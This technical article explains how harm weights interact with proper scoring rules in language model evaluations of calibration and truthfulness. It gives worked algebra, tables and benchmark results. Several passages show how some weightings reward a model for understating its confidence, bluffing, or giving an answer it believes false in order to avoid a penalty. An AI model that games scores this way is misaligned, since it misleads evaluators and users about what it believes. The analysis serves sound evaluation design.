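# Harm-weighted scoring of calibration and truthfulness in language model evaluations

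## What is scored, and where a harm weight can enter

Harm-weighted scoring penalises a language model's false claims more heavily when they could injure someone. It builds on evaluations that ask a model for its confidence as well as its answer, and that penalise errors more when the stated confidence is higher. The usual benchmarks, the fixed question sets that developers use to compare models, do not take potential injury into account.

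Suppose a model says, with 95% confidence in each answer, that Hitchcock's *Vertigo* came out in 1956 and that a healthy adult may take 8 grams of paracetamol a day. The film came out in 1958. The usual limit for paracetamol is 4 grams a day, and 8 grams a day can cause fatal liver damage. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions across 42 topics, in fields that include health, law and the humanities. On every topic, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model would lose one point for the film date and one for the overdose. Yet *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes standards for AI truthfulness, notes that "not all falsehoods are equally harmful".

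### Six answers

Terms like "reliability" refer to several different properties of a model, and a small invented set of answers helps to distinguish them. Here b is the model's belief, the probability it actually assigns to its answer, and r is the confidence it reports.

| Question | Answer | b | r | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release year of *Vertigo* | 1956 | 0.95 | 0.95 | no |
| Adult daily limit of paracetamol | 8 grams | 0.60 | 0.95 | no |
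| Capital of Australia | Canberra | 0.95 | 0.95 | yes |
| Planet with the shortest day | Jupiter | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | Elizabeth Gaskell | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |
| Population of Bruges in 1400 | "I don't know" | – | – | – |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, here two out of six. Truthfulness is the extent to which a model's assertions are true, so it covers only the five claims the model made, two of which are true. A model can therefore raise its truthfulness by declining to answer. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that never asserts anything is trivially truthful, and they also want developers to aim for systems that state the truth when asked.

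Honesty is how far what a model asserts matches what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. The film date is an honest mistake: the model was 95% sure and reported 95%. The dose is something else. The model thought 8 grams only somewhat more likely right than wrong and reported near-certainty, which misstates its belief even though it did not assert anything it thought false. (Outright lying is a further matter, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test by comparing what a model asserts under pressure with what it answers to neutral questions.)

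Honesty is hard to score because an evaluator does not have the values in column b. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes work out from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, and that where they cannot, honesty has no operational meaning.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims are true, so it needs only the last two columns. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model, which is right on 75% of the questions where it states 75% confidence. In the invented set, calibration is poor at 95%, where one of three claims is true, and perfect at 50%, where one of two is true. Five claims are too few to judge a model, but the arithmetic is the same for larger sets. A model can be honest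 without being well calibrated, or the reverse. One that sincerely overrates itself, as with the film, is honest but badly calibrated. Wei and colleagues found that the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence, but a finding of that kind cannot show whether the models misjudged themselves or misreported their judgments.

A plain percentage of correct answers treats an abstention, a reply that declines to answer, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing cannot lower the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that such grading rewards bluffing. The rule that Jackson and colleagues use penalizes wrong guesses. Grok 4 and the high-effort version of GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but 64% and 81% of their respective responses to the remaining questions were wrong answers rather than abstentions or partial answers. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy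 (36%) but guessed less often, and it came first with 4.8 on a scale from -100 to 100. All three models are now old, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page lists a revised question set from October 2026.

On the same scale, the six answers above score 100 × (2 - 3)/6, or about -17. If the model had said "I don't know" about either the film date or the dose, and left its other answers unchanged, the score would have risen to 0.

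### Scoring a stated confidence

A scoring rule is a formula that computes a score from the reported confidence r in a claim and whether the claim is true. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the best known, the Brier score, in a 1950 paper. Written as a loss, where lower is better, it is (r - 1)² if the claim is true and r² if it is false.

| Reported confidence | Loss if true | Loss if false |
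|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Raising the stated confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the penalty by 0.24 when the claim is true and increases it by 0.56 when the claim is false. High confidence therefore improves a model's average score only if the model is usually right when it is confident.

A scoring rule is proper, in the definition that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, use, if a forecaster who wants the lowest expected loss can do no better than report her actual belief. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and two lines of algebra show it. A model with belief b expects the claim to be true with probability b and false with probability 1 - b, so that

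expected loss = b(r - 1)² + (1 - b)r²

= (r - b)² + b(1 - b).

The term b(1 - b) does not depend on the report. The other term is a square, so it is never negative and equals zero only when r = b. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on the same result. It contrasts this with trading profit, which an agent can increase by betting heavily on near-certainties without predicting better.

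For the paracetamol answer, the model's belief was 0.60. An honest report would have given it an expected loss of 0.24, while reporting 0.95 raised that to about 0.36. Underconfidence also raises the expected loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose belief is 0.7. By the formula above, its expected loss is 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it reports either 0.9 or 0.5.

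The evaluator never learns the model's belief b, but under a proper score, a model that minimises its expected loss will report b. This result concerns only incentives, so experiments are needed to show whether a model trained in some other way reports its beliefs when scored by this rule.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, applied the Brier score to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guesses at random and honestly says 25% can expect a loss of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, which they take to be Claude Opus 4.6. This is thinner evidence, since both models' Brier scores round to 0.103.

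A Brier score measures more than calibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that an average score combines miscalibration, the forecaster's ability to tell likely claims from unlikely ones, and the unpredictability of the questions. A perfectly calibrated model can still have a high loss if the questions are hard.

Researchers usually measure calibration by itself with expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of true claims, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of claims in its group. In the invented set, the group at 95% has a gap of 0.62 and holds three of the five claims, and the group at 50% has no gap, so the error is 0.37. The result depends on the boundaries between groups. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten groups of equal width and warn that their results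 are sensitive to that choice.

The more serious defect is that this measure is not proper. Two of the five claims are true. If the model had reported 40% for all five, including the claims about Canberra and the 8 grams, its expected calibration error would have been zero, but its reports would not have helped anyone decide which answer to trust. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, using the example of a weather forecaster who announces the long-run average every day.

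A forecaster who always reports the same number can get a lower calibration error than one who honestly reports the true probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine events whose true probabilities are spread between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who knows and reports each probability will almost never report the same number twice. If events are grouped by reported number, each group then contains a single event, and the gap between the report and the outcome (0 or 1) is always at least one third. A forecaster who knows nothing and always says 0.5 puts all the events in one group, where the error shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. Coarser groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. According to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), with m groups and n events, the error is of the order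 of √(m/n) for the honest forecaster and 1/√n for the constant one. With ten groups and a thousand events, that is roughly 0.1 compared with 0.03, ignoring constants.

Hartline and colleagues construct a calibration measure that honest reports minimise when an evaluator scores forecasts as a batch. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can make honesty exactly optimal. A proper score such as Brier's is therefore the sensible place to start when asking how a harm weight affects honest reporting, because honesty is the best strategy under such a score before anyone adds a weight.

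### Three places for a harm weight

Proper scores penalize confident errors much more than tentative ones, but they don't account for how harmful an error is. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a false claim is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.99. The logarithmic score, a proper rule whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is steeper, with penalties of 0.69 and 4.6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* prefers the logarithmic score where the priority is to avoid "catastrophic false confidence". But both penalties depend only on confidence. At 95%, the wrong film date and the wrong dose each receive a penalty of 0.90 under the Brier score and 3.0 under the logarithmic score, and a steeper curve would still penalize them equally. To penalize the dose more, the evaluator has to add a harm weight, a number from outside the scoring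 rule, which can enter in three places.

The evaluator assigns a question weight to each question in advance and applies it to the whole score, whatever the answer. If drug doses have a weight of 10 and film dates a weight of 1, the loss for a wrong dose is ten times the loss for a wrong film date at the same confidence, and the small loss for a right dose is also ten times that for a right film date. Evans and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that users may want different standards of truthfulness from an AI that gives legal information and one that recommends television programmes.

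An outcome weight multiplies the score only when the claim turns out false. With a weight of 10, a model that is confidently wrong about the dose receives ten times the usual penalty, while a model that is hesitant about the correct dose receives the usual penalty. The rationale is that only false claims injure people, though a patient who hears the right limit at 20% confidence may well ignore it. The weight also lets a model lower its expected loss by stating less confidence than it has.

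An answer weight depends on which wrong answer the model gave. "2 grams" and "8 grams" are both wrong as the daily limit for paracetamol, but a patient who believes the first gets less pain relief, while one who believes the second may get liver failure. An evaluator might give these errors weights of 2 and 20. Someone has to judge each wrong answer to set these weights, whereas a question weight can be set from the question alone.

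The table applies each weight to the Brier loss of a model that reports 95% confidence in its answer about paracetamol.

| Weight | "4 grams" (true) | "2 grams" (false) | "8 grams" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Question weight of 10 | 0.025 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Outcome weight of 10 | 0.0025 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Answer weights of 2 and 20 | 0.0025 | 1.8 | 18 |

The question weight and the outcome weight differ only in the column for the true answer. On a test where the model gets most doses wrong, an evaluator could hardly tell from the totals which weight was used. The difference still matters, because the model has to choose its report while either column could still apply.

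A weight for how false a claim is differs from all of these. Evans and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an evaluator could give each claim an accuracy between 0 and 1 and raise the shortfall, 1 minus the accuracy, to some power, so that a few glaring falsehoods outweigh many half-truths. This measures the size of the error but not the harm it causes. Dating *Vertigo* to 1858, for example, is a glaring falsehood that harms nobody.

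Any such weight raises two questions. The first is whether it improves a measure of honesty, or at least keeps honest reporting the best strategy, as it was under the unweighted score. The second is whether a score that depends on who might get hurt still measures honesty or truthfulness, or instead measures something else, such as caution or safety.

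## Which weights keep honest confidence the best report

A question weight keeps honest reporting the best strategy. If the evaluator multiplies the whole Brier loss by w, a model with belief b that reports r expects to lose w(r - b)² + wb(1 - b), which is lowest at r = b for any positive w. The same is true of every other proper score, because multiplying all the expected losses by the same positive number doesn't change which is lowest. The weight only changes how much misreporting adds to the expected loss. With a question weight of 10, the overstated confidence in the paracetamol answer would add 1.2 to the model's expected loss instead of 0.12.

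Weights fixed in advance keep honest confidence the best report only if they carry no hidden information about whether the claim is true. Suppose an evaluator asks models how confident they are in a set of statements, and weights each statement by the harm that believing it would do. "Drinking bleach cures infections" might get a weight of 10 and "Drinking bleach is dangerous" a weight of 1. Both weights are fixed in advance, but the heavy ones fall mostly on false statements, because dangerous beliefs are mostly false. A model that can't see the weights should therefore expect any given statement to count for more if it turns out false, just as if the weight depended on the outcome. Showing the weight next to each statement solves this, because the model can use the weight as evidence when it forms its belief, and its best report is again what it believes. Weights that depend only on the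 topic, such as drug doses, are much less likely to cause this problem.

### Outcome weights

An outcome weight of k leaves the Brier loss for a true claim at (1 - r)² and raises the loss for a false one to kr². The model's expected loss is then

b(1 - r)² + k(1 - b)r².

Raising r lowers the first term at a rate of 2b(1 - r) and raises the second at a rate of 2k(1 - b)r. The expected loss is lowest where these rates are equal, at

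r = b/(b + k(1 - b)).

Without a weight (k = 1), the best report is the model's actual confidence, b. With k = 5, a model that is 90% sure minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. Its expected loss is then 0.32, compared with 0.41 if it honestly reports 0.9.

The formula is easier to remember in odds, because the weight divides them by k. A belief of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and when k is 5, dividing gives 9 to 5, or 64%.

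| Belief | Best report, k = 1 | Best report, k = 5 | Best report, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Switching from Brier to another proper score doesn't help. Under any score, the weighted expected loss equals the ordinary expected loss of a forecaster whose belief is b/(b + k(1 - b)), multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the report. Under a strictly proper score, the model therefore minimizes its weighted expected loss by reporting b/(b + k(1 - b)) instead of its own belief, b.

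If a model lowers its reported confidence to allow for the harm of a wrong drug dose, the harm can count twice, because users also apply their own caution. A doctor who won't act on anything below 90% has already allowed for that harm. An evaluator who knew k could recover the model's belief by multiplying the reported odds by 5, but only if the model had responded to the weight exactly according to the formula.

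Weights that differ between questions can also reverse the order of a model's reported confidences. With k = 1 for film dates and k = 5 for doses, a model scores best on average by reporting 70% for a date it is 70% sure of and 64% for a dose it is 90% sure of. Anyone comparing the two reports would trust the date more.

An outcome weight can mislead an evaluator even if no model responds to it. Suppose two models assign the same probability to every claim, but one reports that probability and the other habitually reports a lower one. Both assign 90% to a set of claims, and 90% of those claims are true. With a weight of 5, the model that reports 64% will get a better average score than the one that reports 90%, so the leaderboard would rank the badly calibrated model first.

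Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) describe a related problem in weather and economic forecasting, called the forecaster's dilemma. If the public judges forecasters only on the disasters that happened, a forecaster does well by always predicting disaster. A developer who reviews only the false medical claims that reached users creates the same incentive. True claims then have no effect on the score, the expected loss is (1 - b)r², and the best report is zero confidence in everything. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) had already shown that forecasters can game a score whose weight depends on the outcome, and they proposed putting the weight on thresholds instead. The same idea repairs confidence scores, as explained below.

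Outcome weights are already used for reasons other than harm. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to break long answers into single claims and state its confidence in each. They first tried reinforcement learning with a reward that combined correctness and the Brier score. During training, true claims increasingly outnumbered false ones, and about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. To correct for this imbalance, they tried a "weighted Brier" loss that gives more weight to errors on whichever outcome, true or false, is rarer in the current training batch.

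The weight for an outcome is (1 - β)/(1 - βⁿ), where β is 0.999 and n is the number of times that outcome occurs in the batch. In a hypothetical batch with 900 true claims and 100 false ones, a false claim would count about 6.2 times as much as a true one. By the formula above, a model that was 90% sure of a claim should then report 59%.

In practice, the weighting changed little. On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to draw out false claims, expected calibration error fell from 0.154 to 0.143 and the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.188. The model's ability to tell true claims from false ones barely changed. Liu and Wang judged that calibration was still poor and switched to a method that trains the model on pairs of answers that make the same claims with different levels of confidence.

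The small improvement is consistent with the algebra. The model was overconfident, so pushing it towards lower confidence brought its reports closer to how often the claims were true. If its reports had already been well calibrated, the same push would have made its calibration worse.

### Adding or subtracting the stated confidence

A simpler way to penalise confident errors is to add the stated confidence to the score if the answer is right and subtract it if the answer is wrong. Scores here are gains, so higher is better. A model with belief b expects to gain

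br - (1 - b)r = (2b - 1)r.

If b is above 0.5, every increase in r raises the expected gain, so the best report is always 100%, even for a model that is only 51% sure. If b is below 0.5, the best report is the lowest number the scale allows. The rule penalises confident errors, but it rewards confident successes just as much, so a model gains on average by exaggerating its confidence in anything it thinks more likely than not.

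Saadat and Nemzer (2026) use this rule in *Certainty robustness*. They gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, asked for a confidence from 1 to 100 after each answer, and added that number if the answer was right or subtracted it if the answer was wrong. They interpret a positive average as good calibration and a negative one as systematic overconfidence. The table compares each model's published score with the scores it would have received by stating the same confidence on every question, either 100 or its own accuracy.

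| Model | Correct out of 200 | Published score | Always saying 100 | Always saying its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | +69.0 | +69.0 | +58.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | +42.7 | +33.0 | +21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | +39.4 | +31.0 | +20.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | -8.9 | -27.0 | -9.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro came first, with 13,795 points before averaging. It would have earned 13,800 by stating a confidence of 100 every time. Its score is therefore no evidence that it was less confident when it was wrong, although it may have been. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than they could have by stating the same confidence every time, which is possible only if they tended to state lower confidence on their wrong answers.

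Llama 4 Scout's negative score does not prove that it was overconfident either. A model with the same accuracy that always reported a confidence of 36.5 would have been perfectly calibrated overall and scored slightly lower than Scout.

RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, may have the same flaw. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab tested 16 models on 200 cases and compared them with a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could also answer "I don't know". The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

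A correct diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, which works out to 10 per case, and a wrong one with high confidence loses 10. "I don't know" scores zero. Whether the scoring rule is proper depends on the points for the middle levels of confidence, which The Decoder doesn't give.

If the middle levels are symmetrical too, for example with plus or minus 5 points at level 2, the scoring is the linear rule again. A model that is more than 50% sure should choose level 4, one that is less sure should abstain, and the levels in between are never the best choice. A model that chose level 4 for every case and got 138 right would score 760, just above Claude Fable 5, without showing doctors which diagnoses to doubt.

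However, a proper rule can have the same end points. Under this rule, the model gains 2r - r² if it is right and loses r² if it is wrong, which are the changes in Brier loss relative to reporting zero confidence. The expected gain is b² - (r - b)², which is highest at r = b. The next table shows both possibilities, taking the five levels to mean 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

| Level | Linear: right | Linear: wrong | Proper: right | Proper: wrong |
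|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.5 | -2.5 | +4.4 | -0.6 |
| 2 | +5.0 | -5.0 | +7.5 | -2.5 |
| 3 | +7.5 | -7.5 | +9.4 | -5.6 |
| 4 | +10.0 | -10.0 | +10.0 | -10.0 |

If a model is 60% sure of a diagnosis, its expected score under the linear rule is 2 points at level 4 and only 1 at level 2. Under the proper rule, its expected score is 3.5 points at level 2, slightly less at level 3 and still 2 at level 4, so it is highest at the level closest to the model's belief. For this to happen, the middle levels have to add more points for a right answer than they subtract for a wrong one.

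The lab's researchers also say that several models would have scored much better if they had answered less often. That finding doesn't depend on the middle levels, because a model that is right less than half the time at level 4 loses points there on average.

Adding a harm weight to the linear rule still doesn't make honest confidence the best report. If a wrong answer loses kr points, the expected gain is r(b - k(1 - b)), so the best report is 100% when b is above k/(1 + k) and 0% when b is below it. With k = 5, that threshold is about 83%, compared with 50% without the weight.

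### Weighting the cut-offs

An evaluator can penalize confident falsehoods more heavily and still keep honest confidence the best report by weighting the decisions people make using a stated confidence, rather than the outcomes.

Suppose a nurse acts on a model's claim about a dose only if the stated confidence is above a cut-off c. The threshold loss is c if she acts and the claim is false, 1 - c if she doesn't act and the claim is true, and zero otherwise. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) explain in *Weighted Brier Score* that c equals the harm of acting on a false claim divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of ignoring a true one. If acting on a false claim is nine times as harmful as ignoring a true one, c is 0.9.

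Honest reporting is a best strategy under this loss. For a model with belief b, the expected loss is c(1 - b) if the nurse acts and (1 - c)b if she doesn't. Acting has the lower expected loss exactly when b is above c, so a model that reports b always leads her to the decision with the lower expected loss. The loss is not strictly proper, since any other report on the same side of the cut-off c does equally well. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that a plain count of errors is the special case with a cut-off of 0.5.

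Different users have different cut-offs, so the evaluator can add up the threshold losses for all cut-offs between 0 and 1, giving each a weight w(c). Reporting honest confidence is a best strategy at every cut-off, so it is also a best strategy for the weighted sum. It is the only best strategy if no range of cut-offs has zero weight.

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under some technical conditions, every proper score is a weighted sum of this kind, so choosing a proper score means choosing how much weight each cut-off gets. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, treat threshold losses as the basic building blocks of proper scores and argue that the weights describe a score more intuitively than the usual formulas do.

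Weighting all cut-offs equally produces the Brier score. If a claim is false and the model states confidence r, everyone whose cut-off c is below r acts on it and loses c. Adding up c from 0 to r gives r²/2. If the claim is true, everyone whose cut-off is above r fails to act and loses 1 - c, which adds up to (1 - r)²/2. A constant weight of 2 turns these into the Brier penalties, r² and (1 - r)².

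For drug doses, the evaluator may care more about cautious users, who act only on high confidence. One option is to replace the constant weight of 2 with 6c, so that a cut-off of 0.9 has a weight of 5.4 and a cut-off of 0.1 has a weight of 0.6. The loss for a false claim is then the integral of 6c × c from 0 to r, and the loss for a true claim is the integral of 6c × (1 - c) from r to 1:

loss if false = 2r³

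loss if true = 1 - 3r² + 2r³.

To check that this is proper, take the expected loss of a model with belief b:

b(1 - 3r² + 2r³) + (1 - b)2r³ = b - 3br² + 2r³.

The slope of this expression is 6r(r - b), so the expected loss falls as the report increases from 0 to b and rises above b, which makes r = b the only minimum. At a belief of 0.9, an honest model has an expected loss of 0.17. A model that reported 0.64, the best report under the outcome weight of 5, would have an expected loss of 0.32.

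| Reported confidence | Brier: true | Brier: false | 6c score: true | 6c score: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.028 | 1.46 |

The loss for a false claim at 90% confidence is 1.8 times the Brier loss. At 50% the two losses are equal, and below 50% the loss is smaller than the Brier loss. The losses for true claims also go up, to twice the Brier loss at 50% and 2.8 times at 90%.

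An evaluator who increases the loss for false claims must also increase the loss for true claims if honesty is to remain the best strategy. A model that reports its actual confidence, r, must not be able to lower its expected loss by reporting a slightly higher or lower number. So 1 - r times the rate at which the loss for false claims rises must equal r times the rate at which the loss for true claims falls. Once the evaluator has chosen one of the two losses, the other is fixed except for a constant. If the loss for a false claim is 5r², the loss for a true claim must be 5(1 - r)² plus a constant, rather than the ordinary Brier loss of (1 - r)². This is equivalent to giving the question a weight of 5.

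The constant also allows the evaluator to add a fixed penalty H to the loss whenever a claim is false, whatever the stated confidence. This raises the expected loss by H(1 - b), which doesn't depend on the report, so reporting honest confidence is still the best choice. If the model may abstain, the penalty gives it a reason to do so when a mistake would be harmful. But H is the same at 10% confidence as at 99%, so it adds no extra penalty for being more confident in a dangerous falsehood.

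The 6c score is fairly mild. Its maximum loss is 2 for a false claim stated with certainty and 1 for a true claim given zero confidence. A weight of 30c⁴ raises that ratio to 5 to 1, with losses of 5r⁶ for false claims and 1 - 6r⁵ + 5r⁶ for true ones. This score is also strictly proper, but it hardly distinguishes between low confidences. A model that is 30% sure and reports 0% adds only 0.0007 to its expected loss, compared with 0.09 under the Brier score. Most benchmarks are too noisy to detect differences that small, so a model would have little incentive to report low confidences accurately.

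Robert Winkler's asymmetric scoring rules, from his 1994 paper *Evaluating Probabilities*, are another family of proper scores with unequal penalties. Winkler wanted to compare forecasters' skill across different settings, for example places where rain is rare and places where it is common. His rules score a report by how much it improves on a reference probability q. The quadratic version subtracts the Brier loss for the actual report from the Brier loss for reporting q, then divides the difference by (1 - q)² if the report is above q and by q² if it is below.

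A model can't gain by reporting a confidence on the wrong side of q to change the divisor, because that report has a lower expected score than q itself. With q = 0.9, cut-offs above 0.9 count 81 times as much as those below. An evaluator could use such a rule for claims about doses, setting q to the confidence that users should demand before acting, but the penalty for confidence above q in a false claim would be very steep. Reporting 95% for a false claim would lose 9.25 points, and reporting it for a true claim would gain only 0.75.

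Zhu and colleagues propose a weighted Brier score for models that predict a patient's risk of disease. Unlike the weighted Brier loss in Liu and Wang's experiment, it applies its weights to cut-offs, so it is proper. Two of the weightings they discuss peak at a cut-off of one eighth, which is the right cut-off if failing to treat a sick patient is seven times as bad as treating a healthy one. One is concentrated narrowly around that value, for patients with similar harms and benefits. The other is more spread out, for a more varied group or for evaluators who are unsure of the harms. Both emphasize low cut-offs, the reverse of the 6c score, because here the greater harm comes from ignoring something true.

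Honest reporting is optimal under all these scores, but they can still rank forecasters differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare predictions of solar flares from several institutions. A Korean forecast had a better Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 compared with 0.193), but its logarithmic score was infinitely bad because it had assigned zero probability to an event that then happened. The logarithmic score puts far more weight than the Brier score on cut-offs close to 0 and 1, where such mistakes matter. If one forecast has a lower loss than another at every cut-off, it ranks higher under every proper score. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on how the score weights the cut-offs.

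### When the penalty depends on the answer

So far the answer has been fixed, and the model has only had to decide what confidence to report. Usually it also chooses the answer, and a proper score for confidence doesn't guarantee that it will choose well. Under the plain Brier score, an honest model that believes its answer has probability b of being right expects to lose b(1 - b). This is zero when the model is certain the answer is right or certain it is wrong. The model could therefore get a perfect score by answering every question with obvious nonsense and reporting 0% confidence.

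The proper rule in the RadLE table avoids this. An honest model's expected gain is b², so it does best by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability and reporting its actual confidence. Liu and Wang's original training reward, which adds the Brier term to a point for correctness, has the same advantage because its expected value for an honest model is b² plus a constant.

Weights that depend on the answer can stop honesty from being the best strategy, even in a simple test that doesn't ask for confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model thinks the daily limit for a drug is either 4 grams (55% likely) or 3 grams (45% likely). Because an overdose is worse than undertreatment, the evaluator deducts 1.5 points for wrongly saying 4 grams and 0.5 points for wrongly saying 3 grams.

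| Answer | Belief | Penalty if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grams | 0.55 | 1.5 | 0.55 - 0.45 × 1.5 = -0.125 |
| 3 grams | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 - 0.55 × 0.5 = +0.175 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 |

The model gets its highest expected score by answering 3 grams, which it rates as probably false. This couldn't happen if both wrong answers had the same penalty. With a penalty of 0.5 for either, its best answer would be 4 grams, with an expected score of 0.325 points. With a penalty of 1.5 for either, its best answer would be "I don't know".

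The score rewards the model for stating a limit it doesn't believe. "3 grams" would be sensible advice if a patient had asked how much is safe to take, but the question was what the limit is. An evaluator who sees only that answer can't tell whether the model was mistaken about the limit or was avoiding the larger penalty.

The evaluator can account for the different harms without this side effect by asking the model for probabilities and choosing the answer on its behalf. The model reports 55% for 4 grams and 45% for 3 grams. The evaluator uses these probabilities to work out which answer has the higher expected score, passes that answer on to the patient, and gives the model the resulting points. The chosen answer is again 3 grams, with an expected score of 0.175, but now the model has stated that it thinks 4 grams is more likely.

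The model can't raise its expected score by misreporting, because its honest probabilities already lead the evaluator to the choice that scores best under those probabilities. If it exaggerated and gave 4 grams a probability of 80%, the evaluator would choose 4 grams and the model's expected score would fall to -0.125. Small misreports that don't change the choice wouldn't lower the expected score, so this rule is proper but not strictly proper. Adding a Brier score over the reported probabilities makes it strictly proper.

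For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can easily assign a penalty to each wrong option in advance. For open-ended questions, the evaluator would first have to anticipate the possible wrong answers and judge how much harm each could do.

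## Telling the model the stakes, and whether it adjusts

Many evaluations don't require the model to state its confidence. The model either answers or declines, and the evaluator controls how cautious it should be by setting the penalty for a wrong answer. An evaluator who wants more caution about drug doses than about film dates can raise the penalty for doses, and can also tell the model about the higher penalty in the prompt.

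### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. A model that gives its answer a probability b of being right expects to score

b - L(1 - b)

by answering. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, whenever b is greater than

t = L/(1 + L).

Here, t is the correctness threshold. An evaluator can also choose the threshold first and set the penalty to t/(1 - t). The table also shows the expected scores for two of the invented answers, 8 grams for paracetamol, held with 60% confidence, and 1956 for *Vertigo*, held with 95% confidence.

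| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at b = 0.60 | Expected score at b = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | -0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | -3.00 | 0.50 |

The model should give the dose when the penalty is 0 or 1 and decline to answer when it is 3 or 9. It should give the film date at every penalty, even though the date is wrong, because a penalty can only prevent errors when the model's confidence is low.

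C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

Multiplying a question's whole score by its harm makes the question count for more in the total, but it doesn't change the confidence threshold for answering. If the paracetamol question has a weight of 10 and L is 1, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. At 60% confidence, the model expects to gain 2 points instead of 0.2, so it should still answer. To get a threshold of 90%, the evaluator has to raise the penalty to 9 while leaving the reward at 1.

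When the model stated its confidence, extra weight on wrong answers alone rewarded it for understating that confidence. Here the model doesn't report a number, and the same weight makes it decline to answer when it is unsure. The score is a form of the threshold loss in which the model makes the nurse's decision, with t as the cut-off.

### Open and closed rubrics

With L = 0, the score is ordinary accuracy, which rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy scoring is to blame for much of what today's models still confidently make up. The *Nature* paper develops the argument of the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of its four authors work or have worked for OpenAI.

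The preprint compares models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. It reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for the first author's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, so if the scores reward such guesses, models will tend to keep guessing.

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions published by Wei and colleagues. The older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but with an error penalty of 1, it would score -56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score -5. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly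 above o4-mini's 20.2%, which suggests that it had looked less knowledgeable only because it abstained.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that only one of ten well-known evaluations, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a model may do better by guessing, because the ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors.

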